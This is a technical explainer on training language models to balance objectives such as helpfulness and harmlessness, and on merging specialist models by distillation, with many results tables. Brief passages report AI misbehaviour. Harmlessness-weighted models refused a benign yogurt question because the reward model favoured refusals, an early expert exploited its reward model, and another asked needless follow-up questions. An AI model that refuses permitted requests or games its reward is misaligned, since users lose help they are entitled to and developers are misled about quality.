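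w · r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The second term averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, and β sets its strength. It discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

The direct way to serve many preferences is to repeat this training for each one.

### Averaging specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model per objective and then average the parameters:

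θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

A user can choose new weights without further training, and the averaged model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

It is not obvious that averaging the weights of two networks should work, because networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Suppose a network has two hidden units, the first carrying an input a and the second an input b, and outputs the first minus the second, a − b. Another network may have learned the same function with the two units swapped. Each unit's output weight is then 1 in one network and −1 in the other, which averages to 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

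Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parameters largely avoid this problem. Their units already have settled roles, and fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. For small changes, a network's output is nearly linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging failed for networks trained from scratch.

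Their working hypothesis is that, on every objective k, the averaged model scores at least as well as the average of the specialists' scores:

Rₖ(θ(w)) ≥ w₁Rₖ(θ₁) + w₂Rₖ(θ₂)

This puts the averaged models on or above the straight line between the two specialists, but other models could still be better. Rame and colleagues therefore also trained a seven-billion-parameter summarisation model separately for each of a range of preferences, using one reward model that favoured completeness and another that favoured factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging, which needed only two training runs, did about as well as separate training. It scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

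The best coefficients for averaging the specialists may differ from the user's preference weights. For example, a model with one parameter θ might have two rewards, −3(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². The specialists have θ = 1 and θ = −1, and their equal average, θ = 0, gives a mean reward of −2. The best value for equal preference weights is θ = 0.5, which gives −1.5 and requires a 75 per cent weight on the first specialist. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the preference weights as the coefficients or trying several coefficients on held-out examples. Bone Soups, a 2025 extension, trains its specialists on mixed rewards, such as 70 per cent one objective and 30 per cent the other, and adjusts the coefficients to account for those mixtures.

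Multi-objective decoding, which Shi and others introduced in 2024, keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions for the next token:

π(token) ∝ π₁(token)^w₁ × π₂(token)^w₂

Suppose the helpful specialist starts a reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, while the harmless specialist does so 20% and 80% of the time. Combining them with equal weights gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4.

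The rule follows from the solution to the penalised training problem. For preference w, the best policy is

π_w(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(w · r(x, y) / β)

The ideal specialists have the same form, with r₁ or r₂ in place of w · r. Raising them to the powers w₁ and w₂ and multiplying the results gives exactly π_w for whole responses. Applying the rule one token at a time is an approximation, because it ignores how much the specialists' distributions overlap on the rest of the response. It also requires running every specialist for every token.

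### Training one model to take the preference

The methods above train specialists and combine them afterwards, so they never train a model on an intermediate balance between objectives. A model conditioned on the preference is trained on those balances directly, and a language model can receive the preference as ordinary text.

MO-ODPO, which Gupta and others introduced in 2025, puts the weights before the user's question. It draws a random preference, generates two responses, and labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred. Calling the preferred response y⁺ and the other y⁻, it minimises

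−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x, w) / π₀(y⁺ | x, w)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x, w) / π₀(y⁻ | x, w)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from y⁻ to y⁺.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the first response wins by 0.78 to 0.56. At equal weights, the second wins by 0.65 to 0.60. But if one response is better on both objectives, it wins whatever the weights are, so training on that pair doesn't teach the model to adapt to different weights. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B and found that changing the weights barely changed the scores. They suspect that their starting model did not produce varied enough responses, since the original study used a larger model and longer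 training, and its scores did vary with the weights.

Other methods build the preference into the parameters, usually through a *low-rank adapter*. The designer freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536.

Panacea (2024) treats the adapter as a set of directions, each with a strength. Some strengths are learned and apply to every preference, while the preference sets the others:

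W(w) = W₀ + U diag(s₁, …, sₖ, c w₁, c w₂) Vᵀ

Here the columns of U and V are the directions, s₁ to sₖ are the shared strengths, and c is a common scale. One version of Conditional Language Policy (2024) takes the preference in the prompt. Another learns a set of parameters for each objective and mixes the sets according to w. This resembles rewarded soups, except that it trains the sets together on many preferences.

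Panacea and Conditional Language Policy both maximise an average over preferences:

E[w · J(π_w)], with w drawn from a fixed distribution p

Here J(π_w) is the return vector of the model when it receives preference w. The designer has to choose p before training.

### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

Lee and colleagues show that no single choice of p suits every pair of objectives. They drew preferences from a *Dirichlet distribution*, whose parameters α control how the weights spread out. With α = (1, 1), every balance is equally likely. With (5, 5), most draws are near equal weights, and with (0.5, 0.5), most are near the extremes. On a dataset of conversations, (5, 5) was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model's range of trade-offs collapsed.

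A network with shared parameters and limited training may have to do worse on some preferences to do better on others, and the sampling distribution p affects which ones. Suppose 90 per cent of sampled preferences are easy. One model scores 1.1 on the easy preferences and 0.4 on the hard ones, while another scores 1.0 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 1.03 against 0.95, even though it does worse on the hard preferences.

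MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, lets an adversary choose the distribution:

max_θ min_α E[w · J(π_θ(w))], with w drawn from Dir(α)

The model's parameters θ change to raise the score while α changes to lower it. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw eight preferences from the current distribution, generate a response under each, and score the responses.
2. Replace each αᵢ with αᵢ exp(−η gᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how much the average score would rise if αᵢ rose.
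3. Draw 64 preferences from the new distribution and update the model on their weighted rewards, using Proximal Policy Optimization.

With η at 0.1, for example, a gᵢ of −2 raises αᵢ by about 22 per cent. A Dirichlet distribution with limits on α spreads the training over a neighbourhood of preferences. An adversary that picked only the worst preference would ignore the others and might jump abruptly from one to another.

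For the adversary's update, MAESTRO replaces each reward with a smoothed version of its rank among the eight responses. This stops an objective with large rewards from dominating, but the update then only roughly follows the minimax objective. Lee and colleagues call it a heuristic. Rescaling the rewards by their known ranges instead gave similar results.

A preference can have the lowest score and still leave little room for improvement. In the mine with the richer site B, even a perfect agent earns only 6 at equal weights, but 10 at either extreme. An adversary would therefore push training towards the middle whether or not the agent had anything left to learn there. Comparing each score with the best achievable for that preference would fix this, but finding those best scores would require the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

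Lee and colleagues find higher scores at the extremes than near the middle, and say that the adversary concentrates on the middle. Their result for humour and helpfulness is therefore puzzling, because fixed sampling near the middle collapsed the range for that pair. Their plots do not show how α changed during training, which might have explained the difference.

### MAESTRO's results and cost

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. The table gives averages over five training runs. "Worst" is the weighted reward at the preference where the method did worst. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context is a supervised method that writes target scores into the prompt.

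| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst, humour–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |

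Training a separate specialist model for each of 11 preferences took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours each. Training the shared model took slightly less GPU time than training one of these specialists. Lee and colleagues compare its quality with the specialists' only in plots, where it matches or beats them.

The shared model sometimes beats a specialist, which is surprising because a specialist that had found the best policy for its preference could not be beaten at that preference. The specialists may not have finished learning, since each run made only one pass through the data. MAESTRO's prompt, which begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and then describes what each objective means, may also have helped. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the range at the extremes. Before this training, though, the same prompts barely changed the model's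 responses, so prompting alone was not enough.

MAESTRO gained much less on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the post. Its hypervolume was 1.478 and its worst-served preference scored −0.28, against 1.470 and −0.18 for Bone Soups. These objectives conflict less than harmlessness and helpfulness do in BeaverTails. The two reward models ranked a pair of summaries in the same order 44 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, compared with 26 per cent for the BeaverTails objectives.

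Lee and colleagues also scored the responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The new scores exposed a flaw in the original harmlessness model. On the more general conversations, models with a high weight on harmlessness learned to refuse even a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded those refusals, while the new one penalised them. A user who asks for more harmlessness may therefore get responses that score higher on the reward model without being less harmful.

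In another test, a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness was prompted for humour and helpfulness instead. Its scores covered most of the trade-off between the new objectives, a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. It had apparently learned something general about using weights in a prompt.

### Mixing adapters that train together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, found prompts much less effective. Their own method, LambdaMix, gives each objective an adapter and mixes the adapters according to the preference:

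W(w) = W₀ + c (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

The constant c is 16 in the experiments. Both B matrices start at zero, so the model initially behaves the same for every preference. During training, w sets both the mixture that generates the responses and the weights on the rewards. Each adapter learns from all the objectives, unlike the specialists in rewarded soups, which are each trained on only one.

LambdaMix uses group-relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that needs no critic. It generates eight responses to each prompt and judges each response against the other seven. LambdaMix normalises the objectives separately within the group before combining them:

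r̃ₖ = (rₖ − meanₖ) / sdₖ, and U = w₁r̃₁ + w₂r̃₂

It then standardises U over the whole batch to get the advantage of each response.

The order of these steps can change which response wins. Suppose three responses score 2, 4 and 6 for helpfulness and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the raw averages are 1.1, 2.15 and 3.05, so the third response wins, almost entirely because the helpfulness scores are larger. After normalisation, the helpfulness scores are −1, 0 and 1, and the harmlessness scores are 0, 1 and −1. The averages become −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second response wins.

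The disadvantage is that the weights no longer fix how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. If all eight responses are almost equally harmless, normalisation magnifies the tiny differences between them. In the experiments, normalisation raised hypervolume for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, but for only two of the four on a mathematics task.

Training cycles through four preferences: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. The algorithm starts them all at equal weights and gradually spreads them out.

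### LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B

Karouzos and Aletras tested each conditioned model at 11 preferences, using 1,354 prompts from a safety dataset. In the table, a *range* is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores on an objective. A *reversal* is a step at which an objective's weight rises but its score falls. The hypervolumes use scores rescaled from 0 to 1. HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts) trains two adapters separately, merges them into a third, and then trains a router to choose among the three. The two sets of specialists have five models each and use different reward normalisations.

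| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1, 0 |
| Preference in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 |
| HoE | 0.760 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5, 3 |
| Averaged adapters | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3, 1 |
| Specialists, separate normalisation | 0.741 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1, 1 |
| Specialists, combined normalisation | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0, 1 |
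| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5, 5 |
| Model before training | 0.685 | – | – | – |

These are averages, and individual responses can go against the trend. When a user asked about manipulation in marketing, the response's harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness and 5.8 with equal weights, but rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness. The specialist trained for equal weights with separate normalisation scored 5.04 and 7.75. LambdaMix beat all ten specialists on both objectives. Each specialist learned from 32,000 responses, the same number LambdaMix used for all its preferences combined.

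More than half of LambdaMix's lead over the specialists seems to come from how it builds and initialises its adapters, and the rest from training on many preferences. Karouzos and Aletras also trained LambdaMix's two adapters at equal weights only, which makes the pair a kind of specialist with two adapters instead of one. When they tested it at the usual 11 mixtures, it reached a hypervolume of 0.820, well above either set of five ordinary specialists.

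The same experiment gives stronger evidence that preference training widens the range. The helpfulness range was 0.12 when both the mixture and the reward weights were fixed during training, 0.12 or 0.14 when only one of them varied, and 1.93 when both varied.

### Other tasks and models

In the mathematics task, models had to solve a problem while following two instructions, such as a 40-word limit. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.810, compared with 0.695 for the best specialists and 0.522 for stating the preference in the prompt. On Qwen3.6-27B, increasing the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 raised accuracy from 47 to 95 per cent and lowered compliance with the instructions from 98 to 75 per cent, with no reversals in either trend.

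HoE did better than LambdaMix on another model, Olmo 3 7B. Its hypervolume was 0.784 against 0.763 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.558 against 0.529 on mathematics. It also had a much wider range on the safety task, 6.1 points of helpfulness against 3.7. However, HoE needed three stages of training and three times as many responses as LambdaMix.

The specialists on Olmo are a less reliable comparison. Karouzos and Aletras averaged two Olmo adapters, which they describe as specialists trained for the two extreme preferences with separate normalisation. These adapters and their averages had a helpfulness range of 2.95, with no reversals, so the extremes came from the unmixed adapters. But the five specialists of that type had a range of only 0.53, so the two sets of results probably come from different adapters.

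On a third task, models rewrote comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. With separate normalisation, LambdaMix scored 0.386 on Qwen3.5-9B, behind HoE at 0.429 and Panacea at 0.395. Without separate normalisation, LambdaMix had the highest score, 0.438. The test set had only 111 comments, so small differences mean little.

### Why the studies disagree about prompts

MAESTRO puts the preference in the prompt and gets a wide range of behaviour from it. The prompt baseline in the LambdaMix study hardly responds. Neither study tests the other's method, and their training set-ups differ in several ways:

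| | MAESTRO | Prompt baseline in the LambdaMix study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3.5-9B and three others |
| Preference text | Percentages and a description of each objective | Weights beside labels such as "pku_helpfulness" |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Updates from each batch | Four passes | One pass |

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps narrow down the cause. Its method, MOC, also puts the weights in the prompt, as bare numbers between markers. It maximises the weighted reward and adds a penalty when the normalised rewards are too far from the preference vector. The penalty is debatable because it treats a response that beats its target on both objectives as an error. But the model clearly responded to the numbers. On Llama-2-7B, the order of its trade-offs matched the order of the 11 preferences perfectly for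 both pairs of objectives.

Five specialist models, each trained for one preference, were also in perfect order, so MOC did not follow preferences better than they did. MOC had a higher hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness (10.2 against 9.0), but its 11 settings gave it more points to cover the front than the five specialists had.

Terse wording alone therefore doesn't explain the weak prompt baseline. Using a Qwen model doesn't fully explain it either, because He and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.96 with Qwen2.5. But when Karouzos and Aletras ran their own version of MOC on Qwen3.5-9B, both ranges were below 0.2 and 10 of the 20 steps were reversals. He and colleagues had used rank-64 adapters and a learning rate 14 times as high.

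The most likely explanation is that the conditioned baselines in the LambdaMix study had barely trained. Panacea's hypervolume was only 0.006 above the untrained model's, and MOC's was 0.025 above it. LambdaMix used the same learning rate, but the entries of its A matrices started at a typical size of about 0.2, ten times the size of Panacea's. Because each layer uses the product BA, larger values in A give each change to B a larger effect. The same learning rate could therefore work for LambdaMix but be too low for the baselines. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would test this.

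The size of the starting model may also matter. The prompt baseline had a harmlessness range of 1.21 on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 1.68 for LambdaMix, so this larger model made much better use of the same terse text.

Other text can weaken the effect of even a well-trained prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch with a separate input for control signals, which steer it towards concepts rather than towards weights on rewards. When an adversary added text to undo the steering, the steering kept 92 per cent of its effect in that model, compared with 26 per cent in an ordinary model steered by its prompt. LambdaMix also keeps the preference outside the text, but Karouzos and Aletras did not test it against hostile prompts.

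## When are specialists trained separately and then combined?

A designer can also train a specialist for each domain and then train one network, called the *student*, to imitate them all. Every specialist still needs its own training run, but users end up with a single network. Many developers of language models now do this. It is less clear whether the student performs better than a network trained on all the domains together from the start.

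### From Atari games to language models

*Policy Distillation* (2015) describes an early way to combine specialists trained on separate Atari games. The researchers trained an expert for each game with DQN, a deep-learning form of Q-learning, and recorded its play. A single network then learned to reproduce the experts' decisions, switching games every episode. Networks trained directly on several games with DQN generally performed worse than the single-game experts.

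*Actor-Mimic* (2015) used a similar method but trained the student on the experts' action probabilities instead of their value estimates, because the scale of those estimates can differ widely between games. The probabilities were P(a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / τ), where Q is the expert's value estimate and τ controls how strongly the probabilities are weighted towards the action with the highest Q.

Language model developers now commonly combine specialists through *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student with seven specialist teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) count more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4 and nine for Kimi K3.

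### How the student learns

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Copy a starting model several times and train each copy by reinforcement learning on one domain, such as mathematics or coding.
2. Give the student a prompt and let it write an answer.
3. Run the specialist for that domain over the answer to find out how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Update the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the specialist's.

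The student minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the answer:

L = E[Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_d(· | sₜ))], with the answer drawn from π

Here π is the student, π_d is the specialist for the prompt's domain d, and sₜ is the prompt plus the answer so far. The divergence is called "reverse" because the student is its first argument. Imitating the specialist's answers minimises the forward version, KL(π_d ‖ π).

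Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. This position adds 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15, to the loss. Another method takes less compute because it uses only the token the student wrote. It treats log π_d − log π as a reward, where π_d is the specialist's probability for that token and π is the student's. The first token would get a reward of 0.25 and the second −1.10, which average to −0.15 under the student's probabilities, the negative of the loss. Distillation can therefore run on ordinary reinforcement learning software, with feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

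*Motif 3* uses the method that needs less compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a student model that compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In both cases, the specialists' feedback is the only training signal at this stage.

### Why the student writes its own answers

A student that learned only from the specialists' answers would rarely see text containing its own mistakes, so after one slip it might be in a situation that those answers never covered. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* gives this as a reason for using the student's own answers.

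In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point to another problem: several specialists may have more ways of answering than one student can learn. In their toy example, the prompt is 0 or 1 and the model writes two tokens. The answer is correct if the second token matches the prompt, but the model can see only the first token when it writes the second. Each of two specialists handles one of the prompts and always writes that prompt's number as its second token. Both pick their first token at random, since it doesn't affect whether their answers are correct.

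A student could solve both tasks by copying the prompt into the first token and the first token into the second. But half of the specialist's answers to prompt 0 are "1, 0", which this student never writes, so its imitation loss is infinite. The student with the lowest imitation loss picks both tokens at random and is right half the time. Under reverse divergence, the copying student does better. Its loss is log 2, because it writes only answers that its teachers might write. The random student's loss is infinite, because it sometimes ends with a token that its teacher would never choose.

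Training on the student's own answers can also fail if the student starts out badly. A student that spreads its probability for the second token over a huge vocabulary almost never writes 0 or 1, so it learns only which wrong tokens to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore train on the specialists' answers first and then on the student's. In the toy problem, the average reward was 0.5 with only the specialists' answers, 0 with only the student's, and 1 with both phases.

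They also tested the method on customer service for an airline and a telecom company, and on the games sudoku and mastermind. For Qwen3-8B, the table gives the probability, in per cent, that four attempts at the same problem all succeed.

| Training | Airline | Telecom | Sudoku | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 33.6 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 38.7 |
| Specialists' answers only | 31.3 | 64.9 | 77.5 | 39.6 |
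| Student's answers only | 32.9 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 41.8 |
| Both phases | 33.2 | 69.4 | 81.0 | 43.1 |
| Specialists' answers, then mixed reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 54.9 | 84.6 | 48.0 |

A follow-up experiment on the two customer-service tasks supports their explanation. A student trained to imitate the specialists' answers scored 9.9 points below the telecom specialist. Wang and colleagues then removed the roughly 18 per cent of tokens to which their finished two-phase model assigned a lower probability than the specialist did, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points.

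### Does distillation beat mixed training?

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixed reinforcement learning does worse than distillation on the same training budget, but their results are close. Mixed training averaged 55.4, compared with 56.7 for two-phase distillation and 53.5 for the specialists. It scored higher than distillation on three of the four tasks, but its average was lower because of the fourth, telecom. Mixed training was also unstable, and its scores come from the best checkpoint before the run collapsed.

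*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on four kinds of puzzle. The researchers trained four specialists with four billion parameters each, and a student with eight billion. The student's scores are averaged over five checkpoints, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance.

| Method | Average score |
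|---|---|
| Four small specialists | 44.7 |
| Plain distillation | 43.1 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 47.7 |
| Reverse distillation | 58.8 |

Plain distillation improved quickly and then levelled off near the specialists' average, as one would expect when a large student is trained only to match smaller teachers.

Reverse distillation instead trains the student on the puzzles' own rewards and uses the specialists to speed this up. For each token, it calculates the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient g. It also finds the direction d, of length 1, in which reinforcement learning had changed the specialist's predictions. The update is then

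g′ = g + λ (d · g) d

With λ = 0.5 and d = (1, 0), a gradient of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), and one of (−2, 3) becomes (−3, 3). The method therefore also speeds up moves away from the specialist when the reward gradient points that way. Since g′ is zero only when g is zero, using the specialists does not change the points where training can settle. The student reached the specialists' level with 55 per cent fewer updates than mixed training, not counting the updates used to train the specialists.

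Mixed training beat the specialists here, but the specialists were only half the student's size. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, Park and colleagues trained separate eight-billion-parameter models on the same four puzzles for 150 updates each, and these averaged 41.8. The mixed model trained for 300 updates and scored higher on every puzzle, even though it saw only half as many examples of each. Sharing probably helped, though the extra updates may explain part of the difference.

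Gao and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding and instruction following. *Task arithmetic*, in the table below, scales the specialists' parameter changes and adds them to the starting model.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 |
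| Mixed reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| Plain distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| Open-MOPD | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |

Mixed training achieved about half of the specialists' improvement, and plain distillation achieved less. Merging the specialists' parameters beat both and needed no further training.

### Why some domains fall behind

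Plain distillation did worst on following instructions, and Gao and colleagues traced this mainly to the length of the answers. Their loss averages over tokens. Answers to instruction prompts had about 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and coding. Instructions made up 20.3 per cent of the prompts, so their share of the tokens was

(0.203 × 409) / (0.203 × 409 + 0.797 × 10,500) ≈ 1 per cent

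Conflict between the specialists seems to have mattered much less. When all three scored the same token, their probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 only 0.62 per cent of the time, and removing the most disputed tokens from training lowered the student's score. However, this test measures only disagreement about tokens and doesn't show whether the gradients conflict in the shared parameters.

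Open-MOPD gives each domain an equal share of the loss, then shifts weight towards domains where the student is still far from its teacher. It also recalculates the feedback after each update. The average score rose from 28.1 to 31.2. However, the final version also collected more answers at a time, and that change alone raised plain distillation to 29.3, so the other changes added about two points.

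*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found the opposite imbalance in Qwen3.5 models. Feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates. Most of the improvement came from giving the instruction-following feedback less weight. Without that correction, the student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Designers who train specialists separately therefore still have to balance the domains when they combine them. The right correction depends on the training set-up, so they have to measure how much each domain contributes.

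### Why reinforcement learning causes less interference

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* also compares ways of combining the domains of mathematics, science, coding and logic. The table gives the average gain over the starting model, in percentage points, on six benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Reinforcement learning method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist for each domain | 9.3 | 6.5 |
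| All domains mixed | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| One domain after another | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Specialists' changes added together | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Changes added, then brief further training | 10.7 | 8.0 |

A single model trained on one domain after another did better than the specialists, and mixed training came within a point of them. By contrast, *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left the models 8.3 and 11.7 points below where they started when it was done one domain at a time.

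The paper's explanation starts from group-relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Let Sₖ be the gradient that would make answer k more likely, and let Aₖ be its advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average. With G answers, the update is

g = (1/G) Σₖ Aₖ Sₖ, where Σₖ Aₖ = 0

Because the advantages sum to zero, anything common to all the Sₖ cancels out. For example, if two answers have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) and advantages 1 and −1, the update averaged over the two answers is (0, 1). Imitating both answers would instead give their average gradient, (10, 0), which is entirely the common part. Answers in different domains may share much of that part, such as general habits of language, so it is a likely source of interference.

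The paper proves that, for reinforcement learning, the average inner product of two tasks' gradients is at most V₁V₂ in size, where V measures how much the Sₖ differ within a group. The equivalent limit for supervised fine-tuning depends on the full length of the gradients. In the experiments, supervised fine-tuning changed the parameters more than 200 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning on different tasks changed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of about 0.00001.

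The proof limits the size of the interference, but two small gradients can still point in opposite directions, and perpendicular changes can affect each other in a non-linear network. The merged models show some sign of such interference. Adding the specialists' changes together kept only 71 per cent of their gain over the starting model in the smaller model and about half in the larger one. The merged models kept about 95 per cent of the specialists' scores, but those scores include what the starting model could already do.

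The paper also reports a case in which the tasks clearly interfered. Merging a specialist in logic games such as sudoku with the mathematics specialist lowered performance by 4 per cent on mathematics and 6 per cent on the games. Merging the games specialist with the coding specialist caused similar losses.

### Why developers still train specialists

Separate training is popular, and it can make sense even if reinforcement learning causes little interference, because developers' specialists often go through supervised fine-tuning too. Each of Solar Open 2's twelve specialists, for example, had supervised fine-tuning on its own domain before reinforcement learning. By the argument in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, supervised fine-tuning is the stage most likely to produce conflicting changes.

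*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists trained this way. Task arithmetic recovered 37 per cent of their average gain, compared with 72 per cent for Gao and colleagues' specialists, which had diverged through reinforcement learning alone. For the same six, plain distillation recovered 30 per cent and Open-MOPD 69 per cent. Liang and colleagues recovered 97 per cent using a method with more steps. They start from the average of the specialists' and the student's parameters, choose prompts that a specialist can solve and the student can't, and give each specialist equal weight. But the specialists' average gain was only 3.6 points, so a one-point difference changes the recovery rate by 28 percentage points.

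*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) likewise merges five specialists to give the student a strong start before distillation. How well merging works depends on how much training has changed the specialists' parameters. When Wang and colleagues averaged their four specialists, success fell to 0.1 per cent on telecom and to zero on both games. The airline specialist's parameters had changed far more than the others', mostly during supervised fine-tuning, so they dominated the average.

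The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, says that distillation reduces a "see-saw effect" common when developers merge several experts. This is a reason to prefer distillation over other ways of combining specialists, but it doesn't show that one model trained on all the domains would have done worse.

Other reasons for separate training would apply even if tasks never interfered:

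- **Settings.** Gao and colleagues used a shorter answer limit, smaller groups of answers and more training steps for instructions than for mathematics and coding.
- **Cost of experiments.** Wang and colleagues note that each trial of mixed training costs about as much as training on every task separately. With specialists, a designer can change one reward and repeat only one run.
- **Size.** Park and colleagues suggest developing specialists as small models and passing what they learned to a larger one.

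For Beam, Reflection trained one expert for coding, reasoning and other agentic tasks, and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers had to fix the conversation expert's rewards repeatedly. An early version's quality collapsed after it learned to exploit its reward model. They also collected new human ratings every two weeks. Training the experts separately let the developers revise the conversation expert's training without disturbing the other expert.

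The report also describes interference under reinforcement learning. Some customer-service tasks required the conversation expert to ask follow-up questions, and it then began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this behavior by adding penalties to the reward, without splitting the expert in two.

After distillation, Beam's student beat the better of its available teachers on 11 of 15 benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was 3.2 points, on a coding benchmark. This is good evidence that distillation can preserve both experts' abilities, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on both sets of tasks together.

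Reflection also checked for "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. When the developers put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts, performance didn't fall significantly. But models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and it took stronger cues to make them behave like the conversation expert.

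Some of Beam's prompts could come from either teacher's domain. For instruction following, each teacher has an equal chance of scoring an answer. The student then minimises the average of its reverse divergences from the two teachers, and its best next-token distribution is the one multi-objective decoding produces at equal weights. Multi-objective decoding lets a user change the weights for each request, but here the developer fixes them during training.

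## Does the agent follow the preference it is given?

A conditioned policy can offer an excellent range of trade-offs and still give a user the wrong one. Suppose a bug swaps the delivery robot's two weights, so that it crawls when its owner wants speed and sprints when its owner wants to save battery. The robot can still sprint, cruise and crawl, so it gets the same score as a working robot on a measure computed only from its set of return vectors.

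*Steerability* is how reliably an agent changes its behaviour as requested when the stated preference changes. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call it controllability and argue that the usual measures in multi-objective learning do not capture it.

### What the usual measures miss

The table compares a working robot, the robot with swapped weights, and one that always cruises. The averages are over all weights on speed from 0 to 1.

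| Measure | Working | Swapped | Always cruises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 44 | 44 | 36 |
| Expected utility, best policy in the set | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Expected utility, policy actually used | 6.67 | 4 | 6 |
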